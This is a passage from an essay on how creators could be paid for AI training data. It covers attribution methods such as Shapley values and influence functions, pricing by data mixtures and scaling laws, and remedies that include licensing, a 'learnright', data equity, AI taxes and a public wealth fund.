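φ(*i*) = (1/*n*) × Σ [*v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S)] / C(*n* − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every group of sources S that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. *v* is the value of a model trained on a group, |S| is the number of sources in S, and C(*n* − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size that leave out *i*. For the students' questions, the formula gives (30 + (40 + 40)/2 + 40)/3, which is again 36.7.

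Economists like this rule because it is the only one that meets four reasonable conditions, listed in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026). The credits add up to the total value. Interchangeable sources get the same credit, and a source that adds nothing to any group of sources gets none. If a model does two jobs, a source's total credit is the sum of its credits for each.

Someone who thinks people deserve rewards according to how useful their work is will prefer Shapley to leave-one-out, because Shapley gives A's author and B's author equal, nonzero credit. But it takes nothing else about them into account. A's author may have spent ten years on her book while B's author spent a month paraphrasing it, and each still scores 31.7. B's publisher could also publish a third version under another title. Each of the three textbooks would then score 20.8, so B's publisher would get 41.7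 for its two versions and A's author would lose about a third of her credit.

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, which is about paying publishers whose reporting goes into AI answers, proves that two apparent rivals to Shapley's rule are also Shapley values. One splits the money equally, and the other pays whichever publisher broke the story. Each is the Shapley value for a different definition of *v*, what a group of publishers is worth. If a group is worth the share of the material that its members published first, B earns nothing for repeating A. Whether to reward usefulness or originality therefore can't be settled mathematically, and depends on how someone chooses to define *v*.

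### From three sources to billions

Three sources make eight groups to compare, counting the empty one, and each new source doubles the number. *ANML* (2026) gives about a million groups for 20 sources and 10¹⁵ for 50. In principle each group needs its own training run, and pretraining and follow-up for the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts, such as sampling some of the orders in which sources can be added or building the calculation into a single training run.

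Influence functions are another shortcut. They estimate how a finished model would have changed if one training document had counted slightly more, without retraining anything. The score is

influence = *g*(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ *g*(document)

Here *g*(document) lists, for every weight, how the model's error on the document changes as that weight changes, and *g*(answer) does the same for the answer under study. If the two lists point the same way, learning from the document also made the answer more likely. H, the Hessian, corrects for the way the weights interact. It has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 70 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10²¹ entries, which researchers can only approximate. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point where the error can't fall any further, which is rarely true of large models. And since an influence function approximates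 leave-one-out, it gives each of two near-identical textbooks a score close to zero.

Recent reviews are pessimistic about both methods. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) concludes that Shapley values are practical only for sharing revenue among a few major data providers, and that it remains controversial whether influence functions identify the important data in large generative models. Wührl and colleagues called attribution for language models "still largely unsolved" in June 2026. They also point out that similarity differs from influence. A chatbot's story may resemble a novelist's without having drawn on it, and the documents that most influenced it may look unrelated. A novelist paid by influence might therefore earn nothing from outputs that closely resemble her work.

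Some of the tests are also very small. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) compared eight ways of valuing data, including Shapley values and influence scores. For each subject area, it used 12 training examples, three from each of four sources, and it checked the rankings against an estimate of the gain rather than the gain in a full-sized model. It describes this as a smoke test, a quick check that a method runs at all.

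Even if computing were free, it would still be hard to give a creator's work a single score. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) offers a method that accounts for overlap between datasets, but warns that its scores depend on the task, the model and the metric, and don't measure a dataset's intrinsic worth. A novel might score well for storytelling and zero for chemistry, even though the developer sells one model that does both.

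*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) finds that one source's Shapley value shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *I*)/*I* as the number of sources, *I*, grows. A source among a million therefore has a value about 500 times smaller than the same source among a thousand. The value also depends on the source's size and on how far it differs from the rest in ways that affect the model's performance. A sound encyclopedia article that resembles thousands of others would score very low, while a dull document in a rare language might score well.

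By their formula, a source among a million has a Shapley value about 14 times its leave-one-out score, because the Shapley value also includes what the source would have added to much smaller collections. This result is for a simplified model in which performance depends on the mixture of the data, not the amount. Still, its direction is hard to doubt, since a million sources have to share one total.

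Tracing is much easier when a chatbot looks up pages to answer a question than when it relies on its training. If an answer uses five pages, there are only 32 combinations of pages to compare. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), the startup Parallel, which is building a search engine for AI agents, recently launched a program that aims to pay publishers and independent creators by their estimated Shapley value when agents use their work. That could help a reporter whose article a chatbot looks up, but not a novelist whose book was used only in training.

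### Pricing kinds of data

The legal scholar Matthew Sag concluded in late 2025 that payments can't be based on how much each work is used, because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced an output. A collecting society for language models would therefore work more like a tax than like the societies that pay songwriters, and most of the money would go to large rightsholders who already have deals.

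In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez agree that the valuation techniques researchers have proposed so far are impractical. But they think that every time developers train a model, they already produce the two sets of numbers needed to value its data. One is the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer blends different kinds of text. A developer that gives quality journalism more weight than social media comments reveals how much more it values journalism. The other is scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model improves as its developer adds data or computing power. The scaling laws show how much of the model's value to credit to data, and the mixture shows how to divide that amount among the kinds of text.

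EconfIP's *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) treats scaling laws as a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on inputs. The textbook method gives each input a share in proportion to how much 1% more of it would raise output. Suppose a model earns $10 billion, 1% more data would raise its value by 0.2%, and 1% more of everything else would raise it by 0.8%. Data then gets 20% of the total, or $2 billion.

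Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's main mix, but mostly because they are small. How much a developer uses a source relative to its size is presumably more informative, though this measure also needs correcting for repetition. Olmo 3's developers repeated their best pages up to seven times, but *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) reports that each repetition adds less than the one before, so those pages aren't worth seven times as much as pages used once.

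The approach is promising because developers already run such experiments for their own purposes, and the results are reliable enough to act on. Apple's *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* used a few small training runs to predict how well larger models would perform when trained on untested data mixtures. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) endorses the method and stresses that it requires only workable estimates for different kinds of contributor, not an exact price for every document.

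But the method doesn't trace individual creators. It may show that fiction as a whole was worth a certain sum without showing what one novelist added. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* also points out that ordinary scaling laws account only for the size of the data, not for what is unique in it.

Different kinds of data can also make each other more useful. Hamidieh (2026) measured this effect in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, then trained models on the mixtures that the estimates ranked best and worst. The results came out in the predicted order. In the tutor example, a textbook alone is worth 60 and the questions alone 30, but together they are worth 100. The extra 10 comes from the combination, so neither author can claim it as her own. When there is one textbook, Shapley's rule divides the 10 equally, which seems fair but is a convention.

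*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) adds that the value of data depends on what the buyer already has. Textbook A is worth 70 to a developer that has only the students' questions, and nothing to one that also has B. A creator's reward under this approach would therefore depend on which developer's model was trained on her work. Creators would also have to trust the developer's numbers. In the economic model in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026), developers can learn a dataset's quality by running experiments, while its owners see only rough signs of it.

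The weakest step in the argument is inferring what creators deserve from the price of their data. *Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property* (2025) objects that economists speak only metaphorically when they say that each input produced a share of the product. Nobody can divide a harvest into the part the field grew and the part the farmer grew. Likewise, 20% may be a sensible price for data, but it doesn't show that writers made a fifth of the model and engineers made the rest.

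### Eighteen dollars for a novel

If we can't tell one novel's contribution from another's, the obvious fallback is to pay by length. As a second hypothetical, suppose the $2 billion is divided equally over 15 trillion training tokens, or about a hundredth of a cent each. A 100,000-word novel is about 133,000 tokens, so it would earn about $18. A 50-token comment would earn two-thirds of a cent. The volunteers who write Wikipedia and Wikibooks would share $800,000, based on the two projects' portion of the Olmo 3 mix.

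Weighting tokens by the kind of work they come from would still leave the payment for the novel small. If books were 1% of the tokens and the developer valued each book token at ten times any other, the novel would earn about $163. That is far less than the roughly $3,000 per book in the Anthropic settlement, which was compensation for piracy. To pay $3,000 for every 133,000 tokens, the developer would need a pool of nearly $340 billion.

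The $18 doesn't measure what the novelist deserves, because a padded novel would earn more than a tight one, and a novel that took three years would earn the same as an equally long book generated in an afternoon. Chaimanowong warns that paying by volume may encourage creators to submit large amounts of machine-made work, which would take money from people who write their own. The figure is still useful because it shows the result of dividing a fairly generous pool equally, and a perfect method of tracing would only redistribute that pool among creators.

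### Dispensable alone, indispensable together

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told an interviewer in 2024 that creators and publishers tend to overestimate the value of their specific content. The computer scientist Nick Vincent largely agreed in *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no value…?* He wrote that the average effect of removing one person's work is close to zero, and that a paycheck based on it would probably be small. But if everybody demanded a stop to training, model production would almost cease.

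Removing any one writer's work can barely affect a model even when the model depends entirely on writers' work, as a toy model shows. Suppose a million writers each supply the same amount of text, and a model trained on all of it is worth 100. If value is proportional to the fraction of writers included, raised to the power 0.1, then a model trained on half of them is worth about 93, and one trained on 1% of them is worth about 63. Removing one writer lowers the value by about 0.00001, which is that writer's leave-one-out score. All the scores together add up to about 10, but removing everyone lowers the value by 100.

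The developer can also be counted as a participant, since the text is worth nothing in this example until someone trains a model on it. Under Shapley's rule, the developer then gets about 91 out of 100 and the million writers share about 9. If the writers form a union and will only act together, the union and the developer each get 50, because neither can do anything without the other. The split changes even though the books and the model are the same.

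Writers can raise their Shapley value by forming a union. This is a good argument for a union, but it also suggests that the Shapley value doesn't measure what writers deserve, because joining a union doesn't make their writing any better.

The same problem limits the argument in *AI distribution and Shapley value* (2026), by the philosopher Tom Mulligan. He uses the Shapley value to separate what AI companies contribute to their models, such as later training, from what others contributed, such as public data and many of the algorithms. Mulligan concludes that the income the companies deserve is plausibly small. He seems right that they don't deserve all of it, however the shares are calculated, but the size of their share is less certain. If public data, public algorithms and the company's own work are three indispensable participants, each gets a third. If the company's engineers and investors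 are counted separately, the company's side gets half.

A person can deserve something for a contribution that made little or no difference by itself. Suppose ten people are holding up a tent roof that eight could hold. Any one of them could let go and the roof would stay up, but if they all let go, it would fall. It would be absurd to thank nobody just because each could have left. Leave-one-out is therefore the wrong test of whether a person deserves something.

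Being indispensable as a group doesn't entitle people to everything that depends on them. A town would pay almost anything to avoid losing its whole water supply but very little for one more bucket, and we would think badly of a water company that based its prices on the first amount. Creators who claim most of what AI earns because it would be impossible without them are reasoning the same way, and chip makers and power companies could make the same argument.

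*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that people who generate data receive almost nothing for it because any one contribution is worth little given all the others, not because they bargain badly. RadicalxChange replies that prices in this market reflect bargaining power, not value. Each is partly right, because a developer buying from a million separate sellers pays each one only what one more contribution adds, but would pay much more in total if they sold together.

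I see no formula for deciding which of these prices is morally correct, so it is better to ask which groups worked together. Wikipedia's volunteers did, and the organization behind their encyclopedia could receive the money and spend it on the shared work. Novelists mostly worked alone and competed with one another. People who post comments online have little else in common, and there are so many of them that they are almost the whole public.

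None of this makes an individual's payment large. If data creators as a group deserved half of the hypothetical $10 billion, instead of a fifth, the novel would earn about $44. A group can be owed billions even when each member's share is barely worth the cost of sending.

Annotators are the exception, because their employer knows who they are and which answers they rated, and there are few enough of them to make measurement realistic. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* proposes paying annotators by what their data contributes, and argues that exploitative prices drive good annotators out and make models worse in the long run. The rule for measuring contribution would matter a great deal to annotators. Companies often have several people rate the same answer to check one another, and when they all agree, leave-one-out may give each of them no credit for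 being right.

Creators now have to prove who contributed what, because they are the ones asking for money, although developers hold the training records and can run the experiments. Vincent (2026) would reverse this by presuming that developers owe the public a tax for what they took from the commons, and letting them avoid it by showing which data gave their models which abilities. This wouldn't make exact tracing possible, but a developer that thought the tax too high would have a reason to publish its data mixture, which most creators can't now get it to do.

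## Ways of sharing the gains

A developer could pay a novelist directly, pay an organization that bargains for her, give her shares in the model, or pay a tax whose proceeds reach her only as a citizen. Supporters of these schemes disagree about who should pay, who should be paid, and often what the money is for. The purpose affects the amount, since a reasonable price for a book may make no sense as a share of a common inheritance.

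### Buying permission one work at a time

Under an individual license, a developer pays whoever holds the rights to a work for permission to train on it. This suits the idea that people own what they make, and it suits the authorship theory even better, because the rights holder can say no.

Large publishers have done fairly well from such deals. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, reported that OpenAI had signed licenses worth millions of dollars with major publishers, partly to avoid lawsuits, and that Anthropic had announced none. Deven Desai, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said that books cost about $20 each and that Anthropic "should've just bought them". Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, buying them would have been enough, but an author usually gets only a few dollars of the price of a book.

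A novelist on her own has little to bargain with. RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new forms of shared ownership, points out that the company asking for a license usually has the work already. She then can't withhold it, so her main threat is a lawsuit, which she probably can't afford.

Licensing money goes to whoever holds the rights, so a reporter gets nothing when her newspaper licenses its archive unless her contract or union agreement gives her a share. Casual posters are left out too, because nobody will negotiate over a single forum comment.

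### Bargaining together

Under a collective license, one organization licenses many works to the developer and divides the money among its members, as GEMA does for German songwriters. Under a statutory license, the law lets anyone use the works at an official price and owners can't refuse, as with cover songs in the United States. People who see copyright as an incentive can accept either, because creators get paid without billions of separate negotiations.

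The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson examined whether collective licensing for AI training is feasible in a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The Anthropic settlement gives some idea of the work such licensing would involve. To find the owners of about 482,000 books, the settlement administrator collected contact details from the Authors Guild, the Science Fiction Writers of America, more than 170 publishers, the US Copyright Office, sellers such as Amazon, and web searches, according to the *Order on Final Approval* (2026).

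Book authors are easy to find because most books have a catalog number and a publisher, which drawings reposted on a fan site lack. Searching for the authors was also worthwhile because each book would bring in about $3,000. If a license paid $18 for a novel, the result of dividing a hypothetical $2 billion equally, finding the author could easily cost more than paying her.

American writers who want to bargain together also face a legal problem, because antitrust law forbids many agreements among competing sellers. RadicalxChange proposes a narrow exemption that would let groups of rights holders negotiate jointly with the big developers, with an arbitrator deciding if talks failed. Farmers have had a similar exemption since the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922. The Trump administration's legislative framework for AI also urges Congress to let rights holders negotiate as a group. A comparable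 bill for news publishers has repeatedly passed the Senate Judiciary Committee but has never reached a vote of the full Senate.

A writers' cooperative would have less bargaining power than a dairy cooperative, which can refuse to deliver tomorrow's milk. AI companies already have writers' old books, so writers can withhold only future work and their agreement not to sue. That may be enough for news publishers, whose value lies in future reporting, but it gives novelists much less power.

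The organization that signs a collective license also has to divide the money among creators, which it can do only roughly, by length or kind of work. A rough payment may still be better than none. Wikipedia's editors could avoid dividing the money by leaving it with the Wikimedia Foundation.

### The learnright

In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, the law professor Frank Pasquale and his co-authors Thomas Malone and Andrew Ting propose a "learnright", which would give copyright holders an exclusive right to license their works for AI training, alongside the existing rights to copy and sell them. Others have proposed levies or compulsory licenses whose price the law sets. Pasquale, Malone and Ting would mostly leave prices to the market, and expect that holders could then claim some share of what the models earn. The learnright wouldn't depend on whether courts eventually rule that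 training is fair use.

They are thinking particularly of artists whose distinctive styles a cheap generator can imitate, and of news publishers whose stories a chatbot can paraphrase without breaking copyright. Existing law gives both groups little protection because it leaves style and facts free for anyone to use. They also object that copyright policy currently treats machines that process texts better than people who engage with them.

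The learnright comes closest to what many creators say they want, because an exclusive right lets them refuse. It is also the scheme most open to the complaint that it turns copyright into a patent. Limiting it to machines removes the worst of that problem, because students could go on learning freely. But it would still give anyone who has written down facts or common techniques control over them where machines are concerned.

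Platforms may also end up with the learnright, because they can ask creators to sign away any right that can be sold. Casual posters would probably lose theirs by clicking "I agree", and an illustrator who depends on Instagram would have to choose between giving up the right and losing her audience. An unwaivable right to be paid would avoid this, but it would take away some of the creator's control. The learnright is so far a proposal in a law journal, and it would need legislation.

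### Paid more and selling less

Even a payment scheme that gets money to creators might leave them with fewer readers or customers. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model designed with platforms such as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock in mind. These platforms sell photographers' pictures and also let customers generate pictures with an AI trained on them.

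In the model, a platform sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, at a single price. Customers have different tastes and get less value from a picture that doesn't quite suit them. The platform's AI can match any taste exactly, provided it has trained on both creators' work. Each creator incurs a cost to stay on the platform, and if she leaves, she takes her training data with her.

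The mechanism is easier to see with numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 customers, and the stronger creator's picture is worth $7 to someone whose taste it fits perfectly, while the weaker creator's is worth $4. An AI picture is worth $5.50 to everyone. Creators get 30% of what customers pay for their pictures. If the platform has to compensate them, they also split 30% of AI sales equally. With one of the cost levels that Luo and colleagues use in their own illustration, their formulas give these results:

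| | Before AI | AI, no compensation | AI, with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | none sold | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the AI | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Stronger creator's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |
| Weaker creator's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |

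The weaker creator needs $52 to cover the cost of staying, and without compensation she has to earn it by selling pictures. The platform wants to keep her, because without her pictures the AI's output would be worth $2 less and customers would have to work harder at their prompts. So it holds the price of human pictures at $3.51, low enough for 49 people to keep buying hers.

Compensation removes that reason for restraint. Her share of the AI revenue more than covers her costs, so she stays even if she never sells another picture. The platform can now raise the price of human pictures to $6.25 and move most customers to the AI, which brings in $5.50 a sale. The AI is no better or cheaper than before. Both creators earn more, but customers as a group are worse off, and nobody buys the weaker creator's work.

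In this example the platform would make about $4,290 without compensating creators and $3,890 with compensation, so it would pay only if the law required it to. If staying were more expensive for creators, the platform would have to keep human pictures cheaper to retain those creators, and might compensate them voluntarily. As AI improves, payments to creators rise and human sales fall further. Once AI pictures are as good as the stronger creator's, she has no customers either, and both creators only supply data.

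These results depend on the assumption that a creator who leaves takes her data with her. That is reasonable for a stock photo site that needs new pictures or has to renew its licenses. The assumption doesn't fit a developer that copied a novelist's book years ago and doesn't sell books. Such a developer has no reason to protect her sales, so paying her wouldn't remove any protection.

The model also assumes that customers can easily get what they want by prompting. If prompting is hard enough, customers go back to buying from creators. Equal sharing also matters because it lets the weaker creator stay even when her pictures add little to the AI. If payments depended on how much each creator improved the AI, she might earn too little to stay.

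Luo and colleagues leave open whether compensation would keep people making new work, which is the central question under the incentive theory. The weaker creator gets half of the creators' AI revenue almost regardless of how good her next picture is, so she may have little reason to make it good. The authorship theory gives another reason for concern. Writers interviewed about AI training assumed a human audience whenever they mentioned readers. A photographer who earns $763 from AI but has no customers may be pleased with the money and still think she has lost what mattered to her.

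### Shares in the model

In the summer of 2021, a few months after the AI company Anthropic was founded, its leaders circulated a memo proposing to make data creators part-owners, "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers". It became public as an exhibit in the lawsuit brought by Andrea Bartz and other authors. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity*, published in March 2026, credited the memo to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. RadicalxChange's later essay says that nobody outside the company knows who wrote it, but that margin notes show Amodei, his co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones taking it seriously.

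Many artists would recognize the memo's complaint that large companies train models on the work of scattered people, keep the profits, and in the long run make those people's labor obsolete. The memo's author predicted that if nothing changed, AI companies would become unpopular but keep taking data, creators would try to restrict access to their work, and governments would crack down, probably on AI in general.

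The proposed remedy was to treat a trained model somewhat like a company. People who supplied the data would hold equity in proportion to their contribution and receive a share of the profits. Developers would grant these stakes voluntarily at first, and the practice would then become a norm and eventually a legal right. Jones compared the economics to farming and forestry, where many people supply an essential input and the market's structure stops any one buyer from keeping all the value. Amodei thought the world might reach such an arrangement anyway, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony".

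According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has built or publicly proposed this. The obvious reason is that a developer that gave away part of its profits would have to compete with rivals that trained on the same material for free. Amodei saw that difficulty too. It explains why one company wouldn't act alone, but it is a poor excuse for not asking lawmakers to require all of them to share their profits.

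RadicalxChange prefers equity to cash because it is harder to take back. A government can cancel a payment whenever the politics change, but it can't as easily expropriate millions of shareholders. Equity also gives creators a reason to make their work available. But if the model loses money, the shares are worthless, so a novelist with rent to pay might sensibly prefer a smaller check now.

Models go out of date quickly, so someone with a stake in a model from 2024 might already own a share of something nobody runs. If the developer trained a successor partly on the old model's output, creators would want their stakes to carry over. Vincent wants a comparable rule for taxes, under which synthetic data would inherit the obligations attached to the data behind it. Without such a rule, a developer could avoid those obligations by training one model on people's work and the next on that model's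 output.

None of the theories gives most data creators a strong claim to equity. The weights contain little that the novelist owned, and what she deserves depends on her work, so it doesn't rise with the company's share price. The annotator is in a better position. Start-ups that can't afford high wages often pay early employees partly in stock, and his employer knows who he is and what he did. If his wage was too low for the work, shares would be a natural way to make up the difference, but he wasn't entitled to them if the wage was fair.

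### Taxing what developers take

A tax doesn't require anyone to identify individual creators or price their work. Faivre and Cen (2026) add in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that governments already know how to collect taxes and that Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority. They list several recent American proposals, including Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, which technology firms would finance, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for an AI tax. Virginia has approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. These measures concern workers, infrastructure and energy more than creators.

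In *The AI Dividend*, a 2023 essay reprinted on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed taxing large companies that train AI models on public data. The companies would pay a tenth of a cent for every word those models generate, with similar fees for images. The Commerce Department would split the money equally among all US residents, who might each get a couple of hundred dollars a year. In return, developers would receive a compulsory license to train on public data.

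Schneier and Raghavan would pay everyone the same amount, rather than according to their contributions. They argue that working out who contributed to an answer would be difficult and invasive, and that paying by the word would encourage people to write drivel. They are right about both, and the scheme is admirably simple. It would finally pay casual posters, who would get as much as novelists.

Schneier and Raghavan called their fee tiny, but it would have been more than twelve times what OpenAI charged developers for GPT-4's output in 2023. The fee would come to about $750 for a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. OpenAI charged about $60 for the same amount from GPT-4, its best model at the time. A fee set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this mistake.

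The AI Dividend also charges every large company the same rate, including one that used some public text but paid for all its other data. Vincent's "commons-rent tax" is meant to distinguish between companies by how they got their data. It presumes that a highly capable, profitable model got a large part of its value from the data commons. Suppose a company earns $10 billion in rents, meaning profits beyond a normal return, and the law presumes that half of this came from the commons. The company would pay tax on $5 billion, or on only $2.5 billion if it could show that half of the data that mattered came from licensed or otherwise properly obtained sources.

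To earn the reduction, the company would list its datasets and prove how it got each one. It would then show how much it used each source and run experiments to find out which ones produced the abilities in question. Accredited auditors would check the evidence, and tax authorities would set the rules. Companies could also lower their bills by giving back to the commons, for example with data, weights or money for Wikipedia's upkeep. A developer that could trace its model's abilities entirely to licensed data would pay almost nothing.

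Vincent's tax addresses a problem with taxes based on common inheritance, which charge a company that paid for its data as much as one that took it. But Vincent admits that the presumed half is a placeholder, and companies would put great pressure on the auditors. A more basic problem is deciding what counts as proper acquisition. Stack Overflow sold its volunteers' answers under a contract, so a developer could cite that deal as evidence of good behavior. The rules would have to take into account whether the people who wrote the data agreed to the sale, not just whether the platform did. The tax is still only a proposal on Vincent's blog.

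### Half the stock

The most ambitious plan for public equity is now a bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Sanders released in June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with yearly sales above $200 million. Earlier that month, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that companies built AI on humanity's "collective intelligence", from books and songs to conversations, mostly without permission or payment.

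The AI sovereign wealth fund proposed by Sen. Bernie Sanders would own half of each company it covers and could never sell the shares. Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the shares' average market value on payments to the public and on needs such as housing and health care. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office puts the fund's initial value at $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for every American.

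It is unclear where that money would come from. The fund couldn't sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the payments would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit. The fund would own half the stock and get half the dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to provide $350 billion. Until they could pay that much, Americans would receive little income from the fund, even though its shares would be very valuable.

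Sanders gives two reasons for the bill, and they point to different remedies. The first is that developers essentially stole the work of millions of creators, which would justify compensating those creators rather than paying everyone equally. The second is that human knowledge is a public resource, like oil, which supports paying everyone but has nothing to do with theft. Under the bill, a novelist whose book a company pirated would get the same $1,000 as a neighbor who has never written anything, and she would still be owed for the book.

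The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the comparison with oil. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports its argument that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned, while Sanders would take stock from private companies. This is a strong objection to calling the bill a collection of rent, but a weaker one to calling it a tax, because governments tax things they have never owned. If the bill is a tax, the main dispute is whether 50% is too much.

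OpenAI has proposed a milder version. Its spring 2026 policy paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading developers give 5% of their equity, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in July by Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). At the valuations Sanders uses, 5% would be worth $700 billion. If the fund paid out a twentieth of that each year, every American would get about $100.

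President Trump has also talked about giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, and Tom's Hardware reported that Vice President Vance said Trump supports the idea. Companies might welcome a small public stake. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making money. Citizens who got a yearly check from AI companies might vote against rules that reduced it. Participants in a RadicalxChange discussion shared this worry, and Cato makes a related point about a government that regulates companies it partly owns.

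The Sanders bill had not become law by December 2026, and Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was also unlikely to pass. OpenAI's fund and Altman's 5% also remain proposals.

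### Keeping public shares public

Some people would rather give each citizen shares to hold or sell. RadicalxChange warns against this, citing Russia in the 1990s, where the state gave citizens shares in its enterprises and well-connected buyers soon acquired them cheaply. People who need money now will sell an asset that might be worth far more in ten years. A fund that can't sell its shares prevents this, but citizens then have to trust whoever runs it.

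RadicalxChange also describes a scheme called partial common ownership, in which each developer names a price for its most capable models. The developer pays a yearly fee based on that price and must sell to any entitled buyer who offers it. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion and the fee is 5%. If the developer declared a price of $20 billion, its fee would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion, but a public fund could then buy the model for a fifth of its value. Taiwan used a system like this for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer.

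Model weights are harder to hand over than land, because a developer could keep a copy of the model it had sold, and its engineers would still know how to build another. RadicalxChange acknowledges that the highest bidder for an AI model would probably be whoever would extract the most money from it, which the public may not want. It proposes that officials decide which uses are acceptable before bidding starts. Even if nobody ever used the power to buy, the scheme might still be a good way to make developers report honest valuations for a tax.

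### Who counts as the public

Every dividend described here would pay the residents or citizens of one country, but people everywhere wrote the training data. If knowledge is a common inheritance, Sanders's $350 billion should go to the whole world, and each person would get about $43. An American would be disappointed to get that instead of $1,000, but it would be about two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day.

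Schneier and Raghavan think each country could run its own version by charging a fee on AI used within its borders. American companies already collect value-added tax on what they sell in Europe, so this is practical. But the money would go to the countries where the customers are. A rich country where people use chatbots all day would collect far more than a poor country whose novelists and forum users also supplied text. A tax on stock has the opposite bias, since the money would go to the country that can make the companies hand over shares.

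Vincent thinks a single global fund would be morally attractive but a federation would be more realistic. National or regional funds would collect the money, and treaties would commit part of it to worldwide public goods and to institutions that look after the commons. Supporting Wikipedia in languages spoken mainly in poor countries would be a sensible early use, because it would help people whom an American dividend would not reach.

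A national dividend can be reasonable on other grounds. A government may owe its citizens help if AI takes their jobs, and may tax the companies responsible to pay for it. But then it is paying them because they lost work or because they belong to the political community. It shouldn't describe the payment as a return of what they contributed, because people abroad also contributed and get nothing.

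### What payment leaves unsettled

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* told authors that they would get about $3,000 a book, before deductions for costs and fees, and that they could lose the right to sue if they did nothing. Although the law allows this, it is hard to see how someone who never opened the notice has morally agreed to give up that right.

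A statutory license would let AI companies train on creators' work without permission as long as they pay, so it needs a good reason for taking away the creators' right to refuse. If a neighbor borrows your car every week without asking and leaves $50 on the seat, the money makes up for the gas and the inconvenience, but you can keep it and still object because you never agreed to the borrowing.

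There may be such a reason in the novelist's case. The public could gain a lot from models trained on books, and that gain can override her objection if she is paid fairly, just as the public benefit of a railway can override a farmer's objection. It would still be better to ask first, and to leave out authors who refuse when doing so would do little harm. The casual poster's family photos are different, because the public has no comparable need for them. Faivre and Cen think that harms to rights, such as the loss of privacy, may not be suited to taxation at all. The developer should remove the photos from its datasets, and paying the poster $200 wouldn't make it acceptable to keep them.

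Money is an even worse substitute for credit, because it doesn't tell readers who wrote something. People do sometimes sell credit, as when a ghostwriter is paid to let a politician put his name on her book. But she knows what she is giving up, while the volunteer encyclopedia writer chose a license that requires credit. A dividend would pay him as a citizen, but chatbots could still use his articles without mentioning them. Paying him would settle his claim only if he agreed to the exchange, and naming the encyclopedia would probably cost the developer less than payment would.

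### How the theories rate the schemes

Each theory favors a different scheme, so a developer may have to use several at once. Fair play, grouped here with common inheritance, also supports giving money and credit to groups such as Wikipedia's editors.

| Theory | Individual license | Collective or statutory license | Learnright | Data equity | Tax, dividend or public equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
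| **Labor as property** | Good fit: the owner sells or refuses | Good if owners choose to join; weak if they can't refuse | Weak: covers ideas they never owned | Weak: the weights hold little of their work | No support |
| **Desert** | Partial: the price follows bargaining power | Partial: rewards kinds of work, not effort | Partial: pays whoever holds the right | Weak, except for underpaid annotators | No support for paying everyone equally |
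| **Authorship** | Best fit, if the creator herself decides | Only if she can opt out | Good, if she can't lose it to a platform | Little: a share isn't permission | No support |
| **Incentives** | Good for news, weak for existing novels | Best fit for future work | Uncertain: may block useful training | Uncertain: pays late and unpredictably | Only if the money funds new work |
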